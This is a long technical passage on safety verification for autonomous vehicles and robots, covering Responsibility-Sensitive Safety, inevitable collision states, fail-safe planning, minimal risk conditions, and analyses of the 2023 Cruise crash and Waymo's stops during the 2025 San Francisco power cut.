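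A car in traffic works out its proper response to each nearby car separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. This works because no proper response requires a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a front car to accelerate when another approached quickly from behind. A car caught between a fast car behind and a braking car in front would then have to both accelerate and brake, and its computer would have to consider all the traffic at once.

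Where routes cross, one usually has priority, but a car with priority must still brake to avoid a collision if it has room to stop. For example, a driver with a green light must brake for a car still stuck in the junction after its own light has turned red, or for a pedestrian who steps out against a red signal. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible for the collision.

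That last case shows that the guarantee falls far short of ensuring that nobody gets hurt. The fifth rule narrows this gap by requiring the car to take evasive action if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. But the car plans this manoeuvre assuming the other party will carry on as before, so the manoeuvre may fail.

Hasuo describes the assumptions about other drivers as a contract. Each driver must follow it and may rely on everyone else to do the same. If everyone does, no two cars collide, so after a collision investigators can ask who broke the contract. The contract doesn't cover some events, such as Hasuo's example of a comet that hits the car in front and stops it instantly.

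RSS can supply both the switching check and the fallback for a Simplex architecture, but engineers have to write and prove a rule for each of the many kinds of traffic situation. Hasuo suggests using the proved rules where they apply and relying on the primary controller elsewhere, so the proofs cover only situations that engineers anticipated.

A car that has to pull over on the far side of a motorway can keep a safe distance and still be trapped in its lane. An extension of RSS divides such a manoeuvre into steps, such as finding a gap, changing lanes and stopping, and works backwards from the last step to find the conditions for the whole sequence to succeed. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) formally verified parts of a Simplex controller for this task in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*. For the final stop,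 the condition is the same formula as for the cart, and the fallback takes over if two more control cycles of full acceleration could violate it. The model assumes that the surrounding cars hold a constant speed, which is a much stronger assumption about other drivers than a limit on how hard they brake.

### How cautious the numbers should be

The theorem holds for any parameter values that satisfy its conditions, but the safe distance varies widely with the values chosen. This table starts from the example of two cars at 30 m/s and changes one assumption at a time.

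| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 69.9 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 81.1 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 126.1 m |
| Response takes 1 s | 102.8 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 108.9 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 1 m/s², as on ice | 421.0 m |

Larger following distances reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 m long and keeps 69.9 m from the next, a lane carries about 1,440 cars an hour at 30 m/s. If every car leaves enough room to stop even when the car ahead stops instantly, the same lane carries about 820. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this much caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and that a car cannot determine exactly how hard the one in front can brake.

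Koopman and colleagues list reasons why a single set of values cannot suit every road. Most cars are not designed to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some owners fit better tyres or brakes. The rear car's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. Cornering uses grip that the car might need for braking. Slopes matter most where grip is already poor. On ice that allows 1 m/s² of braking, a 6% descent leaves about 0.4 m/s². The stopping distance from 30 m/s then grows from 450 m to about 1,100 m, and on a descent steeper than about 10% the car would not stop.

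The calculated safe distance for two cars at 25 m/s with a half-second response time ranged from 1.4 m, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with poor brakes, to 727 m, for a car on ice behind one that might stop almost instantly. Two cars on the same stretch of road can also face different conditions. After snow, the front car may brake on a cleared wheel track while the one behind, slightly to the side, slides on ice.

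Mobileye replies that regulators should set the values, because they determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others. The values could differ between wet and dry roads, and between human drivers and computers. This would settle who is to blame after a crash, but the values could still be wrong for a particular car, since a front car with unusually good brakes can stop faster than the regulation assumes.

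Koopman and colleagues prefer to divide the car's operating conditions into many narrow regions, which they call micro-operational design domains. One might cover speeds of 54 to 56 mph on a fairly flat, dry, divided highway, and another might cover icy hills. Engineers prove the rule separately for each region, using the worst values that can occur within it. The car then only has to identify which region it is in, and it can use heuristics to do so. For example, a child may follow a ball into the street, and a bridge may be icy in near-freezing weather even if no ice is visible. If the car is outside every region, it falls back on defensive behaviour such as stopping.

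This keeps probability out of the proofs, but the car's safety is still probabilistic because it now depends on choosing the right region. The choice also has to remain right until the car has stopped. If a car begins to brake on dry road and meets ice halfway, it has relied on the wrong proof, even if the choice was sound when braking began.

### Changing the numbers while driving

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that adjusts the parameters as conditions change. Every two seconds, a vision-language model (an AI system that interprets images and answers in words) used the front camera's view to classify the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting. A table converted the surface into a friction value (0.8 for dry, 0.4 for wet and 0.2 for snow), from which the car calculated how hard it could brake and steer. The system increased the following distance when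 visibility was poor. A model predictive controller then drove the car within those limits.

In simulation, the car had to stop behind a lead car that braked hard on a dry road, on a wet road at night and on snow. It completed all 54 runs. The same controller with its limits fixed for a dry road in clear weather completed 81.5% of them, and only half of those on snow. In most of its failures, the car slid out of its lane rather than hitting the lead car, because the fixed limits were set for more grip than the car had.

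Adapting to visibility also made the car leave a longer gap in the dark. When it followed another car at constant speed, the gap averaged 24 m on a clear day and 48 m on the darkest night. With the fixed limits, it averaged 24 m in both conditions.

The limits depend on the model labeling the road surface correctly. After training, it did so in 99.4% of test images, which came from the same simulator as its training images. At one image every two seconds, that would still mean about ten wrong labels an hour, and mistaking snow for dry road would set the limits for four times the actual grip. The system also has no label for ice, which even people can find hard to see. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real roads will require further testing and finer categories.

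*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) adapts the response time instead. In its setup, a car can save energy and computing power by having a roadside server plan its path, but the wireless link delays the car's reactions. If the response time rose from 0.3 s with the car's own computer to 0.8 s with the server, the safe distance in the 30 m/s example would increase from 69.9 m to 93.2 m.

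Dehler and colleagues' system uses the server freely as long as the gap is safe for the server's longer response time. Once the gap is too small for that, the car enters a "guarded" state and prepares its own computer to take over. It switches before the gap becomes too small for the on-board response time plus the switching time. If switching takes 0.05 s, that limit is 72.2 m. They tested the method in simulation and on a real car. This adaptation is easier to trust than one based on friction, because a car can measure its own delays more directly than the grip of a road it has not reached yet.

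### The IEEE standard and present use

IEEE 2846 is the closest thing to an agreed contract. The engineering association IEEE (2022) published it in April 2022 and still lists it as an active standard. For a set of traffic scenarios, it defines the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider when designing a safety model for an automated vehicle. It is meant to be technology-neutral, so developers can meet it with RSS or another model.

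The standard does less than Mobileye's researchers asked of regulators. According to IEEE's working group, it leaves out errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A later document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding suitable values for the assumptions. An amendment to the original standard, 2846a-2025, added scenarios with lane changes and more types of road user.

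Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Mobileye's test fleet of automated cars was using the rule, and Strauss and Mitsch described it in 2023 as the basis of the company's self-driving car. Neither paper gives figures for how often the rule intervenes on real roads or how many crashes it has prevented. Developers outside Mobileye can use a software library that implements some of the rules and works with driving simulators such as the one for Baidu's Apollo system.

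## Inevitable collision states: when no manoeuvre avoids a crash

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does not require a car to prevent every crash, because some cannot be prevented, as with the hemmed-in car on the motorway. Fraichard and Asama named such situations *inevitable collision states* in *Inevitable Collision States. A Step Towards Safer Robots?* (2004). From such a state, every possible path of the machine eventually leads to a collision.

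A machine can be in an inevitable collision state before it touches anything. *The region of inevitable collision*, part of a textbook on motion planning, gives the example of a vehicle 2 m from a large wall at 100 km/h. These states extend farther from an obstacle as speed increases. A car that can only brake, at 8 m/s², cannot avoid the wall if it is closer than 6 cm at 1 m/s, or closer than 48 m at 100 km/h.

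### The largest possible recoverable set

Let a manoeuvre $\phi$ be a sequence of commands that continues for ever, and let $C(\phi)$ be the set of states from which it leads to a collision. The inevitable collision states are those that belong to $C(\phi)$ for every manoeuvre the machine can carry out:

$$\mathrm{ICS} = \bigcap_{\phi} C(\phi).$$

*If the machine moves exactly as predicted, the states outside ICS form the largest recoverable set that any fallback could have.* Suppose that a fallback recovers the machine from state $x$. Its path from $x$ never collides, so $x$ is outside ICS. Now suppose instead that $x$ is outside ICS. Then some manoeuvre from $x$ never collides, and every later state on its path is outside ICS too, because the rest of the manoeuvre is safe from there. A fallback that always chose such a manoeuvre would therefore recover from every state outside ICS. ∎

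For the cart facing a wall, full braking is the best manoeuvre, so no other fallback has a larger recoverable set. At 20 m/s and 60 m from the wall, the gentler fallback that brakes at 2 m/s² would crash the cart, but the cart is not in an inevitable collision state because full braking would still stop it in time.

When disturbances are possible, every recoverable set still lies outside ICS, but there may be no fallback that covers every state outside ICS. A fallback has to work whatever the wind does, while a state is outside ICS if at least one manoeuvre would avoid a crash with the wind known in advance.

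### A robot in a corridor

Braking is not always the best manoeuvre. Suppose a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s is in a corridor, and an obstacle as wide as the corridor is approaching from 12 m behind at 3 m/s. The obstacle hits the robot after 4 seconds if the robot stops, but after 8 seconds if it drives away at top speed.

A pocket in the side wall 5 m ahead would save it. The robot gets there in 3.3 seconds and the obstacle in 5.7, so the robot could even wait 2.3 seconds before setting off. If the only pocket is 15 m ahead, the robot needs 10 seconds and the obstacle only 9. The robot is then in an inevitable collision state, although nothing will touch it for another 8 seconds if it flees. (These figures ignore the robot's size and the time it takes to speed up and turn.)

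In general, if the obstacle is $g$ metres behind and the pocket is $x$ metres ahead, the robot escapes when

$$\frac{x}{1.5} \le \frac{g+x}{3}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad x \le g.$$

To avoid a crash, the pocket must be no farther ahead of the robot than the obstacle is behind it. Stopping never helps, because the obstacle gets 3 m closer every second the robot stands still.

### Why the exact set is out of reach

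Computing ICS exactly requires considering every manoeuvre, every obstacle and an unlimited future. The effect of leaving something out depends on whether the program omits manoeuvres, obstacles or future time.

A program can safely test only some of the possible manoeuvres. If it finds one that never collides, the state is not an ICS. If every tested manoeuvre collides, an untested one might still have worked, so the program may reject some safe states. In the corridor, a program that tested only stopping would reject every state, including those from which the robot could easily reach a pocket.

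Leaving out obstacles is dangerous, and so is considering them one at a time. A car may be able to avoid a child in its lane by swerving left, and avoid an oncoming car in the left lane by staying in its own lane, but it may have no manoeuvre that avoids both. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids this problem only because none of its responses requires a car to speed up.

Checking only a limited time ahead is also dangerous. In the corridor, a program that checked only the next five seconds would find no collision if the robot fled, even if the corridor had no pocket. Fraichard (2007) points out in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* that a longer limit does not solve this in general, because a collision may occur after whatever limit is chosen. The fallback checks in earlier sections avoid the problem by requiring each tested manoeuvre to end in a terminal set.

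Fraichard used these requirements to examine robots that had worked among the public. Rhino, Minerva and Robox guided visitors around museums and an exhibition. They chose only speeds from which they could stop before hitting anything, but treated moving people as stationary. MAid, an automated wheelchair tested in the concourse of Ulm's central station, assumed that people would keep their speed and direction, and ignored collisions more than a fixed time ahead. None of these machines could guarantee safety around moving people, yet none had noticeable collision problems. Fraichard thought this was because people avoided the robots, and that the robots might have hit someone if the people around them had been blind. If so, the robots' good safety records were partly due to the care people took around them.

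Later programs came closer to the definition. Parthasarathi and Fraichard (2007), in *An Inevitable Collision State-Checker for a Car-Like Vehicle*, tested a car's states among fixed and moving obstacles without a time limit. But *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* found most approximations either too cautious or without a proper guarantee, and its own method achieved indefinite safety in only two special cases. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* trains a network on exact solutions for representative surroundings, so that a robot can quickly estimate whether it can still avoid a collision. The network can err in either direction, so its estimate alone does not prove that the robot is safe.

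Even an exact check for inevitable collision states may be of little use in a crowd. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues observe that so many states there may lead to a collision that a robot avoiding all of them stops and waits too often. They instead estimate the probability of a collision and let the robot proceed when that probability is low enough.

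### At rest before the collision

If a machine cannot guarantee that nothing will hit it, designers may settle for *passive safety*, which means the machine will be at rest before any collision. This requires much less knowledge of the future, because the machine only has to avoid obstacles until it stops.

The cart in the earlier example is travelling at 20 m/s while a truck rolls towards it at 5 m/s. The cart needs 50 m to stop, and the truck covers 25 m in that time, so the cart is passively safe if it starts braking at least 75 m from the truck. To avoid a collision altogether, it must then reverse until it is moving away at 5 m/s, and it needs an endless empty track behind it. If its motor can accelerate it backwards at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by another 6.25 m before the speeds match, so the cart must start braking at least 81.25 m from the truck.

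A stricter version, *passive friendly safety*, requires the machine to stop early enough for others to avoid it. If the truck driver needs one second to react after the cart has stopped, and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², the truck travels another 10 m. The cart must therefore start braking at 85 m. That is slightly more room than it needs to escape in reverse, but it does not need empty track to reverse into. The guarantee depends on the driver paying attention.

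Neither version guarantees that nobody gets hurt. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes a car waiting in a queue at a traffic light when a distracted truck driver hits it from behind. The car is at rest, as passive safety requires. In the corridor, stopping would make the impact worse, because the obstacle would hit a stationary robot at 3 m/s but a fleeing one at a relative speed of only 1.5 m/s. Stopped vehicles have also caused harm on real roads.

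### Driving no faster than one can see

A machine can only keep clear of obstacles that it knows about. If a car can see $D$ metres ahead, takes $\rho$ seconds to respond and brakes at $b$, it can stop for a stationary obstacle at the edge of its view only if

$$v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le D.$$

With 20 m of sight, a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², the limit is about 12.8 m/s, or 46 km/h. Better software can raise this limit only by shortening the delay.

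The limit is lower if the hidden obstacle may be moving. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) describes a delivery robot that adds together its own braking distance, the distance an oncoming obstacle could cover at top speed, and a buffer. Without the buffer, a car that might meet an oncoming cyclist travelling at 5 m/s has to stay below about 8.5 m/s (31 km/h) to stop before the cyclist reaches it.

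*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) extends the backup control barrier function to hidden obstacles. Its filter accounts for possible obstacles anywhere the robot cannot see, moving in any direction at up to a known speed. If that speed is 1 m/s, the area the robot must avoid two seconds from now extends 2 m beyond the hidden area on every side, plus an allowance for the size of the robot and the obstacle. The simulated fallback must stay clear of these growing areas.

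The robot provably avoids every hidden obstacle that the prediction covers if two main conditions hold. The fallback must end in a valid terminal set, and whenever new sensor data changes the prediction, the robot's current state must still be recoverable under the new prediction. The second condition is hard to meet because a moving obstacle can create a new hidden area close to the robot, and the proof includes no way to prevent this.

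Kim and colleagues tested the filter in September 2026 on two kinds of simulated robot, one with limited braking and the other with a limited turning rate. Both had a top speed of 1 m/s and could see up to 10 m. They had to visit a series of points in a 30 m by 30 m area, among moving obstacles that hid one another. For each robot and number of obstacles, the researchers tested every method on the same 100 random scenarios.

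| | Robot with limited turning | Robot with limited braking |
|---|---|---|
| Most obstacles tested | 30 | 50 |
| Trials completed at that number | 86% | 70% |
| Average computing time per decision | 4.1–4.5 ms | 1.6–3.9 ms |

The filter completed more trials than any of the five other methods at every number of obstacles. Four of those methods planned whole paths and took 7 to 187 ms per decision. One of the four was designed for fixed objects that block the view, which put it at a disadvantage.

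The other 14% and 30% of trials ended in a collision or with the filter unable to find a permitted command. These failures do not contradict the theorem, because the simulated filter did not meet all of the theorem's conditions. It checked the fallback only at separate points in time and used a practical substitute for a terminal set. A true terminal set may be hard to find here because, if the robot gets no new information, a hidden area that grows at 1 m/s eventually fills any enclosed space. When Kim and colleagues relaxed the terminal condition, the robot with limited braking completed more of the crowded trials, but the proof no longer applied.

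They also recreated a blind crossing with two small wheeled robots and a wall. An ordinary barrier filter, which accounted only for visible obstacles, reacted too late and the robots collided. With the new filter, the robot steered away from the hidden area before the other robot appeared, and reached its goal.

### A fail-safe path against all lawful behaviour

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes a reasonable worst case for other drivers. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines the worst case by what traffic rules permit. Under this standard, which the paper calls *legal safety*, the car never causes an accident, whatever lawful action others take.

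Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the check in detail:

1. The car's ordinary planner proposes a path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The checking program calculates every place that each of them could lawfully occupy at each moment.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car can still avoid all of those places.
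4. From that point it plans a *fail-safe trajectory*, which brakes if braking is enough and otherwise swerves into another lane. The trajectory must end in a state that is safe from then on, such as standing still in a suitable place.

If this succeeds, the car may follow the proposed path up to the switching point. If it fails, the car continues with the last combination that passed. The inductive argument is the same as for Black-Box Simplex, and the late switch resembles gatekeeper's.

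The recoverable set is larger when the planner can swerve as well as brake. In the tests, it could brake at up to 4 m/s² or accelerate sideways at up to 8 m/s², after a delay of 0.3 s. At 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), stopping for a stationary obstacle takes 28.3 m. Moving sideways by one 3.5 m lane takes only 17.2 m of forward travel, if that lane is free. Below about 7.5 m/s, braking takes less distance than swerving.

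Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, using foam dummies and simulated road users, and the car avoided a collision in all of them. In one, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The BMW accelerated towards a foam car, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it just in front. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, a pedestrian stepped out too late for the BMW to brake in time, and it moved into the next lane. In a separate test on recorded urban traffic, Pek and colleagues used a planner that did not account for other road users, and the car still carried out only safe trajectories.

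To find out how often the check would interfere with normal driving, Pek and Althoff recorded a person driving a 17 km route near Munich four times in afternoon traffic. They then ran the check on the recordings, treating the driver as the primary controller. On the drive with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks passed, and they examined the other 101 (1.64%) by hand. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

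| Reason the check failed | Checks |
|---|---|
| *Justified* | |
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| Car's picture of its surroundings too uncertain | 18 |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 |
| *Unjustified* | |
| Program did not know the right-of-way rule | 33 |
| Optimiser failed to find a trajectory | 14 |
| Another vehicle drove off the map | 7 |

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. This is a small drawback given the guarantee, and most of it comes from faults that engineers could fix. The justified half is weaker evidence than it seems, because in 18 of those 47 cases the program could not determine whether there was any danger. The test also could not show how the traffic would have reacted to the interventions.

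A road user who breaks traffic rules can still hit the car, even though the prediction adjusts to that person's misbehaviour. The guarantee also assumes the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

### Hazards half a second ahead

How often a sudden hazard is already unavoidable depends mainly on speed and warning time. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) give figures from a November 2026 test of AI models that plan a car's path from camera images. They took 4,273 real driving scenes from two collections, with the car moving at 5 to 40 km/h. They added a pedestrian or a stationary car to the images, placed where the moving car's front bumper would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later.

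With 0.5 seconds of warning, braking at 8 m/s² could not prevent the collision in 22% of the samples from one collection and 28% from the other. With a second or more, braking could always prevent it. A car travelling at $v$ m/s needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop, and a stationary object $t$ seconds ahead is $vt$ metres away, so the car can stop in time if $v \le 16t$. The limit is 8 m/s (29 km/h) with half a second of warning and 16 m/s (58 km/h) with a full second, and every car in the test was slower than 58 km/h.

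These shares assume brakes that act instantly. With the 0.3-second delay that Pek and Althoff allow for, a car could stop for an object half a second ahead only below 3.2 m/s, or about 12 km/h. However, Theodoridis and colleagues considered only braking along the original path. Swerving might avoid some of the collisions they class as unavoidable, so some of these samples may not be inevitable collision states.

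Unavoidable collisions explain little of the six models' poor performance. The best result came from one model that produced a safe plan 38% of the time when a pedestrian stood two seconds ahead. Two of the models write out their reasoning, and for most of the pedestrians they wrote that the car should slow down or stop, then planned a path that did not brake enough. An ordinary object detector found 99.3% of the added objects in the front-camera images, so a fallback that braked for detected objects would have had the information and time to prevent many of these collisions.

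Brief extra training on similar scenes made one model brake much harder. Showing the model the object raised its share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points before the training and by 41.4 points afterwards. This improvement does not guarantee a safe plan in the next scene.

### Deciding that a crash is unavoidable

A car that cannot avoid a crash can still reduce the harm by braking to lower the impact speed or by choosing what to hit. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) reports that a 2021 German law requires automated cars to have a system for reducing harm. If some damage is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority and must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

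To follow such a law, the car has to determine when a crash has become unavoidable. If it does so too early, it may prepare for an impact that it could have prevented, and if it does so too late, it has less time to prepare. Testing only a few manoeuvres keeps a car well away from inevitable collision states, but it is not a cautious way to decide when to stop trying to avoid a crash, because an untested manoeuvre could still work.

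Goodall points out that programmers also have to decide in advance how an automated car should crash. For example, a bus on a two-lane bridge suddenly veers into the car's lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which might avoid a collision but would probably cause a worse one. A human driver would decide in the moment, whereas the car follows a rule that a programmer wrote months or years earlier.

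## When stopping is not safe: Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco

Most of the road vehicles described so far brake to a halt as a last resort. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to move it afterwards, so its stop has to remain safe until help arrives. The stop may be unsafe if the car misjudges its surroundings when choosing a fallback, if the definition of a safe stop leaves out something important, or if many cars stop at once.

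In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath it. In December 2025, cars run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped in the street during a power cut in the city.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

The automated vehicle industry calls the terminal set the *minimal risk condition*. The usual definition comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which sets out the levels of driving automation and describes this condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 4, where a car drives itself within set limits without a human driver in reserve, the automated system must be able to reach this condition on its own.

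The definition does not specify where the car should stop. Depending on the fault and the circumstances, the car may halt in its current path, leave the traffic lanes or drive back to its depot. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that J3016 disclaims safety as part of its scope. The British standards body's definition, in *Minimal risk condition* (BSI, 2023), is slightly broader because it covers "collision or other loss", but the form of the stop still depends on where the vehicle is designed to operate.

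Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), asks whether a stop in an active traffic lane should count as a safe fallback. A stop on a wide shoulder with hazard lights flashing clearly does. For harder cases, Smith distinguishes the condition a car is supposed to reach from the less safe one that may be all it can reach when something fails.

California's rules used to call the minimal risk condition a "low-risk operating condition". California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January 2026 draft of its new rules, replaced this with SAE's wording, which requires the car to be stable and stopped but does not require the risk to be low.

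Manufacturers therefore make most of the decisions. In documents filed with a state regulator, Cruise (2024) described a scale of responses to malfunctions. After some faults, its cars pulled over, parked and switched on their hazard lights. After a total loss of the main driving system, they stopped in their lane.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

The same filing contains a reconstruction of the crash by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove across the intersection toward a crosswalk. A pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk against the signal, walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

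The times below count from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 m from the point where it will hit her. |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car, now at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer right. |
| 0 s | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software records a side impact. |
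| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | It stops. |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph. |
| 3.8 s | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement. |
| 5.8 s | The car detects that its wheels have turned by different amounts, and begins to stop. |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest about 20 feet (6 m) beyond its first stop. |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had commanded the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed. It concluded that the first collision might not have been avoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical, because the planning software did not account for a possible collision between her and the Nissan, even though the car had tracked her as she stopped in traffic and had predicted paths for both that were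 consistent with one. Slowing down at that point would have given the car more time.

The fallback failed after the first stop. Cruise's software based its response to a collision partly on where the car was hit. The frontal impact should have led to an emergency stop, after which the car would have stayed where it was. But the software recorded a side impact, so it chose the milder response of pulling over in the outermost lane.

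The software located the impact using the pedestrian's last tracked position. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors used for this, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car.

A second error then set the car moving. The car was already in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for pulling over. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for a better place to stop. If the software had identified the impact location correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

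Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Pulling over would have been reasonable if the person had been safely to one side of the car, but the person was underneath it. A proof that the car could pull over correctly would not have helped, because such a proof assumes that the computer's estimate of the state is accurate enough, and here it was not.

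### Choosing a fallback when the state is uncertain

The remedy for a wrong state estimate is the one used earlier for the cart's inaccurate speedometer, which is to run the check for every state that the evidence allows. Let $E$ be the set of those states, and let $R_k$ be the recoverable set of fallback $k$. The car may use that fallback only if

$$E \subseteq R_k.$$

After the impact, the pedestrian might have been beside the car or beneath it. Pulling over was acceptable only if she was beside it, while staying still would not have added to her injuries in either case. The car should therefore have stayed where it was until it had evidence that nobody was underneath. Exponent similarly said that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

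This test requires the car to keep a record of what it has recently detected. Its tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent after the Nissan hit her, although she was still nearby. Koopman argues that a car should locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone under it, before it moves again. He also argues that it should wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. A pause of little more than three seconds would have let them connect before it moved, though they would have needed longer to understand the scene.

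The fallback also needs to be checked while it is running. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The spinning wheel at 3.8 seconds was another sign that something was wrong. A car braking at 8 m/s² can stop from 7.7 mph in about 0.75 m, but this one kept moving for another five seconds. It stopped because of the mismatch between its wheels; the software never identified that a person was trapped. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

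In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. It also states that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The report does not explain how the new software handles other impacts whose location is uncertain.

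Cruise never used the update in driverless service in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended the company's permits on 24 October, accusing it of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise did not regain permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the company.

### A stop in the wrong place

Staying still was right for this crash but is a poor general rule. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, recounts a January 2023 complaint by San Francisco's transport authority that driverless cars had been stopping without warning in traffic lanes, for minutes to hours. The stops the public reported were concentrated on downtown streets, at junctions and on routes used by buses and bicycles. That August, Cruise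 cars blocked emergency responders and froze at junctions. Koopman suggests that criticism of such stoppages may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane so quickly.

A terminal set that requires only that the car be at rest therefore includes unsafe states, such as a car stopped in front of a fire station or on a tramline. The set needs further conditions, such as being out of the traffic lanes, clear of rails and not in the way of emergency vehicles. The fallback then has to do more than stop the car, and the car needs enough working equipment to do it. In one J3016 example, a car that loses its main electrical supply uses a backup source to reach a minimal risk condition.

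Adding conditions also shrinks the recoverable set. A car whose fallback must end out of traffic has no permitted place to stop on a narrow bridge with no shoulder, so a strict check would keep it off the bridge. A company that wants to serve the far side has to accept stops in traffic on the bridge, or arrange for someone to move a stopped car quickly.

International rules have the same gap. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft used the more modest term "mitigated risk condition" and required manufacturers to report when a car failed to reach one. In a comment that April, SAE pointed out that this requirement would not cover cars that reached the condition in an unsafe place, a term the draft did not define, or conflicts with others on the way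 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Under this requirement, Cruise's pull-over could have counted as a success because it ended with the car stopped.

### A reactor that is shut down but still hot

A nuclear reactor is a starker example of a machine that can remain dangerous after it stops. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products of earlier fission keep releasing *decay heat*, which is roughly 6–7% of full power just after shutdown, 1.5% after an hour and 0.5% after a day.

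When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three reactors operating at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out most of the emergency power that the cooling systems needed, and all three cores eventually melted. An hour after shutdown, Unit 1, the smallest of the three, was still producing about 20 MW of heat, compared with 1,380 MW at full power. That was enough to boil away more than 30 tonnes of water an hour.

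A reactor's shut-down states can form an invariant set only if the cooling will keep working, so engineers must include the cooling, its power supply and its water in the state they check. They must also ask which single event could disable both the reactor and these supports, as the tsunami nearly did for the whole site.

A parked car produces no decay heat and can stand at the kerb for days without help. But a driverless car stopped in a traffic lane may need a working data link, a person to answer its request for help, or a crew to fetch it, and a single event can strain all three.

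### The power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak and that Waymo's cars froze mid-ride. Videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

*Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's own account, explains why. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that its choice is safe. California's rules distinguish a *remote assistant*, who gives a car information or advice, from a *remote driver*, who steers or brakes it.

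Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so most of them evidently coped. But their requests for confirmation spiked, a backlog built up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Police were directing traffic at major junctions, and the city's emergency department had advised people to stay at home. The account does not give the number of requests, the number of cars that stopped or the streets they blocked, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gridlock Waymo caused.

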